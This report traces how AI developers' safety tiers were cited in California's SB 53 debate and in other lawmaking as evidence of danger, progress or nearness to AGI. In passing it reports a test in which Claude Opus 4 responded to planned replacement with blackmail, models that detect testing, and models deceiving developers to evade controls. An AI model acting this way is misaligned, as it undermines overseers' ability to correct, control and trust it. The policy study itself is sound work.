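# How AI developers' safety designations are cited in lawmaking as evidence that AGI is near

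## What does a developer declare when it moves a model to a higher safety tier?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each publish a policy on severe risks. In it, the company lists dangerous things a future model might be able to do, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards once a model can do them. Safety tiers are these levels of capability and the safeguards that go with them. A designation is the company's announcement that it is treating a particular model as belonging to one of the tiers. Each company defines its own tiers and decides where its own models belong.

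Since 2025, legislators, officials, campaign groups and AI companies have cited safety designations when arguing for rules on AI. Some point to the specific danger, some to the speed of progress, and some to the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a possible future AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. How well a designation supports these arguments depends on what the company declared, which varies considerably between announcements.

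### From a threshold to a designation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its policy, defines severe harm as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. To qualify for the closest tracking, a capability must be measurable and have a plausible causal route to severe harm. The harm must also be one that people could not cause with older tools, such as those of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas met these criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research. OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, so a model could become much more persuasive without changing tier.

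OpenAI sets two thresholds for each risk area, High and Critical. Before releasing a model, it runs automated tests with pass marks chosen in advance. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, since an attacker may find a way around refusals. It still treats the score as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting can later improve the same model's performance. If doubt remains, it can order "deep dives", such as expert attempts to misuse the model or wet-lab studies. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI asks for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", not a decision based on scores alone. The panel then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision.

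A model that OpenAI rates High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force in 2025, the company had to apply stronger protections to a model that reached a threshold, and also to a model that it had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below one. A designation made on the second ground is a precautionary designation, meaning that the developer cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold but has not shown that it has.

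*Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Anthropic announced its first activation of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) on 22 May 2025. Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 while stating that it did not know whether the model needed it. It said it was acting early so that it could develop and test the protections before they became necessary, and it kept open the option of removing them if further tests put the model below the threshold. Classifiers, which are smaller programs that screen what goes into and comes out of the model, blocked extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. More than 100 security controls guarded the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft. The new deployment measures did not cover misuse unrelated to such weapons, or single facts that anyone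 can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

In 2026, OpenAI moved from a precautionary notice about its model Astra to a finding. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. OpenAI had gathered more evidence in between. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for writing exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into a break-in. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of those problems before, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had come to light between June and August 2026 in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it built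 a chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. This evidence is considerably stronger than what Anthropic claimed for Claude Opus 4, though all of it concerns hacking.

### What the thresholds measure

In OpenAI's scheme High means that a model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, while Critical means that it could open a new one without ready precedent. What that amounts to depends on the area:

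- **Biology and chemistry.** A model at High gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. The usual word for such help is uplift: how much more a person can do with an AI model than with existing tools such as a search engine. A model at Critical can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole making of a biological threat by itself once someone connects it to the right equipment.
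- **Cybersecurity.** High covers a model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish, or automate the finding and exploiting of flaws that matter in practice. Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or to devise and execute a novel attack on a hardened target from nothing more than a stated goal.
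- **Self-improvement.** At High, the model's effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months.

OpenAI rates each risk area separately, so one model can hold several ratings. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on two models released on 17 November 2026, shows separate assessments for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. The larger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol were both rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but only Astra reached High in self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in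 High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Their self-improvement ratings differed even though they were about equally good at exploiting recent browser flaws. In OpenAI's test, Astra managed to run code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts and Sol in 50.5%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Models rated Critical in cybersecurity can still fail against strong defences. In tests by the security firm Irregular, no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

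*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, summarises the 2024 version of the policy, under which either help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or autonomous AI research could trigger ASL-3. For Claude Opus 4 the concern was only weapons, specifically whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them. In 2026 Anthropic used two narrower thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones whose damage could far exceed that of past catastrophes.

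Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, points at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. It too sets them by risk area, with separate levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, among others. It places an early-warning alert below each level, so a model that sets off the alert has not reached the level and the company has time to prepare.

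### The designations in order

Three notices from early 2025 came before any designation, and all three later came up in California's debate over state law. In February Anthropic stated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not need ASL-3 but that a coming model might. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) repeats that judgement. In April OpenAI placed o3 below High in its system card but warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The same month Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the early-warning alert for cyberattacks. The table sets these notices beside the designations that followed.

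| Date | Developer and model | What the developer announced | Risk area | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | ASL-3 not needed, but a coming model might need it | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Advance warning |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, o3 | Below High, but close to it | Biology | Advance warning |
| April 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Early-warning alert passed, Critical Capability Level not reached | Cybersecurity | Advance warning |
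| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Precautionary |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | High | Biology and chemistry | Precautionary |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High | Cybersecurity | Precautionary |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1 safeguards kept in force, CB-2 not crossed | Chemical and biological weapons | For CB-2, a finding that the model fell short |
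| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cannot rule out Critical | Cybersecurity | Precautionary |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Cybersecurity | Threshold met |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | High in self-improvement, Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry | All three of OpenAI's areas | Thresholds met |

Anthropic's warning of February 2025 and OpenAI's of April each led to a designation about three months later. Those designations were precautionary and don't show that the warnings came true, because neither company had shown that its model could do what the threshold describes. The first definite finding in the table that a model had crossed a threshold dates from September 2026. The November finding on self-improvement was also definite. OpenAI "determined" that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the threshold, according to the system card passage reproduced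 in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi.

The June 2026 entry shows how close these judgements can be. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic accepted that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant uplift to well-resourced attackers, but judged that it fell short of CB-2.

Comparisons across the table need some care because the companies have been revising their policies. Anthropic (2026) published a rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and adds a safety roadmap and regular risk reports with a procedure for outside review. Anthropic rewrote the policy partly because the capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, according to the news item *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy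 v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Five weeks later, Anthropic amended the text again to clarify its threshold for AI research. After 2025, the ASL-3 label is therefore a poor basis for comparing Anthropic models.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity had still not changed by September, when OpenAI applied two conditions to Astra that repeat the 2025 wording almost exactly.

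### AGI and the three claims

None of OpenAI's six thresholds mentions AGI, although the framework opens with the company's mission to make AGI benefit all of humanity. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves out unpaid tasks. The broader meaning given above, an AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, is the relevant one here. Both definitions require ability across many kinds of tasks, while a safety tier concerns one kind of danger.

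Safety ratings and claims about AGI often appear together in public. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, called Astra the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI also announced the launch with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", which Axios used in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A listener could easily take the rating as support for the slogan, though the rating is not meant to measure general ability. Late in November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared thresholds that are meant to measure it. They rest mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI called its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

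A speaker who cites a designation may therefore be making any of three claims. The sentences that follow are invented examples of what a state legislator might say after reading about ASL-3 and Claude Opus 4.

The danger claim is that a specific harm is near, as in "Anthropic cannot rule out that its new model would help someone build a biological weapon, so companies should have to screen for such requests." This is close to what Anthropic declared. It becomes misleading only if the speaker drops the "cannot rule out" and presents a precaution as proof that the model has this ability.

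A legislator making the progress claim argues that AI is advancing quickly: "In February the company said this model's predecessor did not need these protections, and by May it was using them, so a law written for today's systems will soon be out of date." This argument needs evidence from at least two dates and some assurance that the tests and thresholds stayed comparable between them. A precautionary designation weakens the comparison because it doesn't establish that the newer model reached the threshold. Developers' own statements do give the claim some support. Anthropic gave "the pace of progress" as its reason for expecting that models after Claude 3.7 Sonnet might need ASL-3, and OpenAI wrote in its framework that reaching High in self-improvement suggests that AI self-improvement may be beginning to accelerate.

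The strongest claim is about AGI: "The companies' own ratings show that machines as capable as people are only a few years away, and we must legislate before they arrive." To conclude this from an ASL-3 designation, the legislator must also assume that a model that gives people more help in making weapons can also do nearly all cognitive work. Anthropic's May 2025 announcement contains no such assumption.

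## How did developers' warnings enter state AI laws?

The warnings that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in early 2025 reached state law mainly through California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, calls it the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI (the most capable models of the day).

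Experts working at the governor's request quoted developers' warnings in a report. Staff of an Assembly committee used two of the warnings quoted in that report to argue for an amendment, and part of the amendment became law. The committee also told legislators that AGI might be close, but it cited other evidence for that claim.

### Newsom's veto and the call for evidence

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a stricter 2024 bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training began, keep the means to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing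 a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee the rules.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) from the Office of the Governor of California, he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he insisted that any law rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of the technology. He also objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, though smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people were using a system in a high-risk setting.

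Newsom asked for observations of what models can do and an account of where those abilities are heading. Developers' system cards can provide both, because they report tests on a current model and sometimes include a forecast about the next one, as several did in early 2025.

Senator Scott Wiener argued in his office's reply to the veto of SB 1047 that the companies themselves acknowledged that the risks were "real and rapidly increasing". He also rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. He could not yet cite a designation such as ASL-3, which Anthropic first activated almost eight months later.

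Newsom then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to lead a study. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and the final report on 17 June, while Congress was considering a ten-year bar on state AI laws. In *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), the Office of the Governor of California described the group's task as an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, repeating the demand in the veto almost word for word. The governor's office mentioned no safety tier in that announcement and made no claim about AGI.

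### The "capability jumps" in the California report

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took up the governor's question in section 1.4, which covers what had changed since the veto. They describe rapid improvement, above all in models that reason through a problem in many steps and in agents that can book a reservation or order groceries with little supervision. Then they turn to danger. They write that evidence of two risks had grown even since their own March draft: that models help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that people lose control of AI systems. In support they cite what the companies had published about their own models, which "reveals concerning capability jumps across threat categories". They list five notices:

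- In late February 2025, OpenAI rated its risk Medium, the level below High, for weapons, cybersecurity and model autonomy.
- In the same month, Anthropic warned that the model after Claude 3.7 Sonnet might need ASL-3.
- In April, OpenAI warned that o3 was close to High in biology.
- Google reported the early-warning alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It thought a revision in the next few months might reach the Critical Capability Level itself, at which a model makes high-impact cyberattacks at least ten times cheaper.
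- In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

Only the last of these is a designation. The others are ratings below the upper tiers or forecasts that a later model might reach those tiers.

The word "jumps" is also too strong for most of the items, because showing a jump takes at least two readings on the same scale. OpenAI said at the start of its April warning that it had written the same thing in an earlier system card, for its research tool deep research, so its judgement about biology had not changed. It added that it expected the rapid growth in capability to continue, but that was a forecast. Google's notice suggests that earlier models had not set off the alert, though the new model was still below the level that matters. The best case is Anthropic, which judged in February that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not need ASL-3 and by May could not say the same of Claude Opus 4, though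 even this was a change in what Anthropic could rule out.

Section 1.4 also contains evidence that does not depend on anyone's safety tiers. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and in tests Claude Opus 4 helped users find dual-use biological knowledge and source nuclear-grade uranium. These results are more direct evidence of danger than a company's statement that it is close to a threshold it set itself. But they come from tests, and Bommasani and colleagues concede that the field lacks a rigorous science of AI evaluation. They add that models can often detect when they are being tested, so tests may understate the harm they could do after release.

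Bommasani and colleagues argue that good policy can draw on prediction and theory as well as on harms that have already happened. They write that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm. This example supports the general principle better than it supports relying on developers' warnings about their models. The effects of a nuclear weapon follow from well-established physics, whereas a judgement that a model is "on the cusp" of helping novices depends on the kind of evaluation that the same report calls immature.

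The report's historical examples give a better reason for taking the companies' warnings seriously. Tobacco and oil companies knew more about the risks of their products than the public did, and misrepresented those risks. AI developers likewise know more about their models than anyone else, though Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to them. They recommend a "trust but verify" approach, in which the companies' expertise informs the rules and outsiders check the companies' claims. On that view, a warning in a system card is a reason to require more disclosure and commission independent tests, but it doesn't establish how dangerous the model is.

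In section 1.1 of the report, Bommasani and colleagues call AGI "an uncertain variable" that could affect both the benefits and the drawbacks of AI. They note that experts disagree on how to define and measure it, whether anyone can build it, and when. They also find partial evidence for each of three views of the coming years: slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress. They don't connect AGI with the safety tiers in these passages. They use the companies' notices to support the danger claim set out earlier and, through the word "jumps", the progress claim.

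### The sentence about Claude Opus 4

The report garbles the only designation in the list. Bommasani and colleagues write that Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed". Read literally, this means that Anthropic added the safeguards because it thought they might be unnecessary.

Anthropic had given the opposite reason for the safeguards in May 2025, when it announced that it could no longer clearly rule out that a model had reached the ASL-3 threshold, as it had for earlier models.

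If Anthropic was unsure, both versions are technically true, since the safeguards might or might not have been needed. But only the possibility that they were needed explains why anyone would add them, so the sentence fails as an explanation, though it describes a real doubt. The most likely cause is a slip with a double negative, because the sentence appears among examples of growing risk, where a remark that the safeguards might be pointless would make no sense.

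The small mistake still matters to anyone who uses the report as a source. A reader who takes the sentence literally could conclude that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards for show. Another reader, suspecting a mistake, might overcorrect and report that the model needed ASL-3, which Anthropic had not claimed either. Readers have to check Anthropic's own documents to find the accurate reading, which lies between these two.

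There is no sign that the error influenced SB 53. The Assembly committee borrowed from the same page of the report but quoted neither of its passages about Anthropic.

### AGI and the tiers in the committee's analysis

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed SB 53 before its hearing on 16 July 2025. Committee analyses matter in California because members have them at hand when they vote. This one is more than fifty pages long and covers AGI on page 13 and the safety tiers on pages 25 and 26.

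The committee wrote that the race to build AGI was on and that "the finish line may not be far away". It used the working group's definition of AGI. As evidence, it cited strong results that OpenAI had reported for o3 in tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, in some cases better than human experts' results. It also cited forecasts by two chief executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI had put AGI perhaps "a few thousand days" away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had suggested that it might come sooner. A footnote to the sentence about Amodei also refers the reader to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues.

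This is fairly thin support. Three thousand days is a little over eight years, which not everyone would call near. For Amodei's view, the committee cited a web article of predictions by technology executives, all of whom have a commercial interest in the subject. The o3 results are the strongest evidence, but the working group had warned that scores on exams designed for people can be a poor guide to what a model does in practice. The committee also reported that some experts doubted whether "these vaguely-defined milestones" were imminent or even attainable, citing a *New York Times* article.

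The tier warnings come twelve pages later, in an explanation of amendments Wiener had agreed to make. The committee quoted Google's statement about Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's about o3, both taken from the working group's report. It cited them to show that both companies had used thresholds to describe their models, not to argue that a disaster was close. The committee argued that thresholds were "ubiquitous", that they show how a company gauges risk and which risks it puts first, and that outside experts can test a model against them to check the company's report. At that point the bill asked developers to describe their tests and safeguards, and the committee wanted them to disclose their thresholds as well.

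The committee's argument for disclosure relies on the companies having thresholds, which nobody disputed, and not on any model being near one. The committee did not infer from the tiers that AGI was near, and its argument would hold even if AGI were fifty years away or the warnings were wrong. If OpenAI had exaggerated how close its models were to helping novices with biological weapons, for example, that would be a good reason to make the company publish its threshold so that others could check.

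Likewise, the committee's analysis does not connect its passage on AGI to the safety tiers. A campaigner who cited it as a case of legislators treating safety designations as a sign of AGI would be misreading the analysis. The mistake would be easy to make because o3 appears in both discussions. Page 13 presents its test scores as suggesting that AGI is close, and page 26 cites the warning about biology in OpenAI's system card for the model.

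The committee's argument about thresholds assumed that outsiders could repeat a company's judgement using its published thresholds. But OpenAI asks its safety panel for a holistic judgement of all the evidence, and Anthropic later admitted that its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Such judgements are much harder for an outsider to repeat than a test. The committee also slightly overstated the contrast between thresholds and testing, since OpenAI's quoted warning is explicitly based on "several of our biology evaluations".

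The analysis does not mention ASL-3, although Anthropic had activated it eight weeks earlier. The committee did cite the system card for Claude Opus 4, under loss of control. It described an experiment in which testers led the model to believe that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and the model responded with blackmail. By September, committee staff had softened the wording from the model having "blackmailed the engineer" to its having indicated an intent to do so, which suggests they were checking how they described the companies' findings.

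### Which threshold rules survived

Wiener's July amendments would have required developers to publish the thresholds, report on them for each new model, and tell the Attorney General the first time a model reached one. After further negotiation, Assembly amendments on 5 September produced the final version, according to the California Legislature's analysis of that version, *SB 53* (2025). The Senate accepted the amendments by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The table compares the July and final versions, using the amendment text in the July analysis and the summary in the committee's second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) of 11 September.

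| Subject | Amendments of 16 July 2025 | Bill as passed in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Publish them and explain how the company judges whether a model has reached each one | Publish how the company defines and assesses them |
| Response | Publish what the company will do at each threshold | Publish how the company applies safeguards in light of its assessments |
| Each new model | State whether it has reached a threshold and what the company did about it | Summarise the risk assessments, their results and other steps taken under the company's policy |
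| First time a model reaches a threshold | Report it to the Attorney General within 15 days | No such duty |
| Outside checks | Annual audits from 2030, and a statement of how far outsiders can reproduce the assessments | No audits, but a description of how the company uses outside assessors |

The bill kept the central duty in a looser form. Large developers must still publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and these thresholds may still have several tiers. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary of the signed act by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists transparency in "defining and assessing catastrophic risk thresholds" among the act's main requirements. The duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

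In July, the definition of a "critical safety incident" had five parts, the last of which was reaching one of the developer's own thresholds for the first time. By September that part was gone, so a developer no longer had to report an incident merely because it found that its model could now do something dangerous. Three of the remaining four parts require actual harm: theft or leaking of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

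Under the July wording, OpenAI's finding on 1 September 2026 that Astra met the Critical threshold would have obliged it to notify the Attorney General within 15 days. Its precautionary notice of 7 August probably would not have, because the amendment used the word "attaining", and a company that cannot rule out that a model meets a threshold has not said that the model attained it. Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 would have been exempt for the same reason. Such a rule would also have given developers an incentive to keep saying they "cannot rule out" a threshold for as long as they could.

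The version of SB 53 that passed does not require a report after either announcement. The public can expect a summary of the company's assessments by the time the company releases the model. For models that a company uses only internally, the state's Office of Emergency Services receives a confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish its two notices about Astra when it did.

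The act did attach legal consequences to the tiers by requiring large developers to comply with the policies they publish, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. If a policy promises certain safeguards at a given tier, the developer is legally bound to apply them once it places a model in that tier. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A careless designation made after SB 53 therefore carries some legal risk for the company, which the designations of 2025 did not. The company can still rewrite its policy, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

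### What the opponents contested

The July analysis reproduces long letters opposing SB 53 from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, and from a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce. In the letters, they objected to the bill's definitions, its scope and the burden it placed on companies. Neither group disputed the developers' warnings that o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro was near a threshold, and neither mentioned AGI.

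The Chamber of Progress came closest to challenging the evidence. It complained in a letter that the bill covered "hypothetical scenarios that may not reflect real-world AI capabilities", and that companies could be investigated over what a model might enable, even if it had not demonstrably done anything. Precautionary designations such as ASL-3 do concern what a model might be able to do, so a legislator who accepts the objection should give them little weight as grounds for regulation. The Chamber also criticized the bill for identifying developers by a $100 million compute cost, a test that the bill before the committee did not contain.

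The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, and allied groups answered this in their own letter. They wrote that large developers "themselves warn that their AI systems could pose serious risks" and had voluntarily promised to address them. They accepted that the evidence was incomplete, but argued that the bill would help complete it by making companies publish what they found, and would ask little of companies already doing most of this voluntarily. That is a strong argument for a disclosure law, but a weaker one for a ban or a licensing scheme, which would require the state to act on the evidence as well as collect it. The sponsors, too, referred to the companies' warnings in general terms, without naming ASL-3 or any other tier.

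The Chamber of Commerce coalition argued that the law should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size. It wrote that training compute was a poor proxy for risk because a small company could build a dangerous model, just as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small company could build a powerful one. The working group had similarly recommended using compute thresholds at most as a first filter, and had cautioned against general thresholds based on developer size. The committee nevertheless added a revenue test, first $100 million and later $500 million, to spare start-ups. It took the first figure from a proposal that Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing.

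Following the coalition's argument would give safety tiers a larger role in the law. The coalition wanted to measure capability instead of compute, and the developers' thresholds were the most developed measures of dangerous capability cited in the debate. If California had used those thresholds to decide which models to cover, however, each company would have decided for itself whether the law applied to its models. Compute is a cruder measure, but a company can't change it by reinterpreting its own policy. In the final act, compute and revenue determine who must comply, and a company's thresholds are part of what it must disclose.

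Several of the coalition's more specific objections found their way into the bill:

- The July bill counted the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" as a dangerous capability. The coalition pointed out that ordinary software can do this, and it asked for a focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what older tools such as search engines already pose. The September bill covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, and it excludes information that is available elsewhere in substantially similar form. That brought the law closer to OpenAI's framework, which also leaves out harms that people could cause with older tools.
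- The coalition objected to publishing safety protocols "in specific detail", which it likened to a bank posting a plan of its security cameras online. The final bill asks how a company approaches each subject, and the coalition acknowledged the improvement in its September letter.
- It wanted companies to be able to rely on the model cards they already publish in place of a new kind of report. The final bill accepts a system card as a transparency report if it contains the required information.

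The last change is the most relevant to the tiers because developers usually explain their designations in system cards. Companies had published these cards voluntarily, and the change let them use the cards to comply with the law.

Despite the concessions, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet still opposed the bill in September unless legislators amended it further. They repeated the point about small developers and called the $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error. The committee called the amended bill "very light-touch" and listed the compromises, including the removal of the audits. Anthropic had meanwhile endorsed the bill.

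### What reached the statute book

By 11 September the committee's account of the evidence had become lopsided. Staff kept the passage about the AGI "finish line" in the second analysis, with the same sources, but dropped the section on amendments, which had contained the quotations about Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The analysis therefore included a claim that AGI might be close but none of the developers' tier warnings. It also omitted newer evidence. In April, OpenAI's system card had described the High threshold in biology and chemistry as close. On 17 July, one day after the earlier hearing, OpenAI made its first High designation in that area, for its ChatGPT agent, because it could not rule out having reached the threshold.

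The developers' warnings entered the act itself, but only indirectly. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the legislature's findings, which open the act and explain why the legislature passed it. One finding states that the California report and testimony at legislative hearings "reflect the advances in AI model capabilities that could pose potential catastrophic risk". The July version of the findings contained no such statement. It cited the working group only for its principles, and elsewhere mentioned growing evidence of catastrophic risk.

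The finding makes two of the three claims, that capabilities are advancing and that they could pose a catastrophic risk. It does not mention AGI or any company, tier or model. A lawyer who wanted to know which advances the legislature had in mind would have to follow the references in section 1.4 of the California report to the system cards.

Senator Scott Wiener's office made the connection more openly in *What They Are Saying*, a collection of endorsements of the bill from the week after it passed. The office quoted the working group's sentence about "concerning capability jumps" and inserted the names of OpenAI and Anthropic in brackets. It used the sentence to show that leading companies and researchers acknowledge "increasing risks of catastrophic damage" as models become more powerful. This is mainly a claim about danger, though it also refers to progress. The release also quotes Stuart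 Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who said that researchers and company leaders agree that AI could cause catastrophes "in the near future". Neither he nor Wiener's office mentioned AGI.

Anthropic had written that it could not rule something out. The working group summarized this and the other notices in the system cards as "jumps", and Wiener's office then quoted the summary without the notices. Each step is defensible alone, and the working group lists its evidence. But someone who reads the sentence only in the press release cannot tell that four of the five notices fell short of a designation and that the fifth was precautionary.

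The Future of Privacy Forum reports that Newsom called the act a blueprint for other states when he signed it. His phrase "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders" comes almost directly from the working group's introduction.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), before the California committee's July hearing. In September, Governor Kathy Hochul had still not decided whether to sign it. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The committee compared the two bills in both of its analyses. They defined severe risks similarly, and both required a written safety policy, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents. New York's bill was tougher on enforcement, giving companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California's, and allowing penalties of up to $10 million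 for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

For anyone following the safety tiers, the more important difference is what each bill would make public. According to the committee, California's bill required a transparency report for each model a company released, while the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, did not. In California, a designation would therefore normally become public when the model was released, in the summary of the company's assessments. In New York, it might appear only in the company's general safety policy or in a report after something had gone wrong.

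The RAISE Act also influenced SB 53. In July, the committee cited it, along with the working group's case for independent evaluation, to support annual audits, which Wiener then added and later gave up. The committee also asked whether SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents was too slow, given the RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline. This led to a 24-hour limit for incidents that threaten imminent death or serious injury, which remained in the final act. On these points, the committee relied on another state's bill and the history of other industries, and did not cite any developer's safety tier.

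Bommasani and colleagues report that legislators in Illinois, as in New York, were considering bills that would require frontier developers to publish safety protocols and undergo annual outside audits. They describe these bills as part of a wider movement among the states, which introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024 alone, and urge states to align their rules so that developers do not face a different set in each.

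## What did members of Congress and their witnesses cite?

In the letters, bills and hearings of September 2026, members of Congress and their witnesses relied mostly on incidents in which AI systems had got past their controls, warnings by people who worked at the companies, and chief executives' public statements. They relied less on developers' safety designations, though they could draw on the same notices as California's legislators and, by that month, on OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Claims that machines would soon match or surpass people came mainly from insiders and outside experts.

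### Forecasts before there were tiers

Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, chaired a hearing on AI rules on 25 July 2023, two months before Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy. No developer had yet placed a model in a safety tier, so senators relied on what their witnesses expected. Blumenthal opened by telling the witnesses that a number of them had "put the timeline at 2 years" for the most severe biological dangers, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He added that it might be shorter because chips and algorithms were improving faster and faster.

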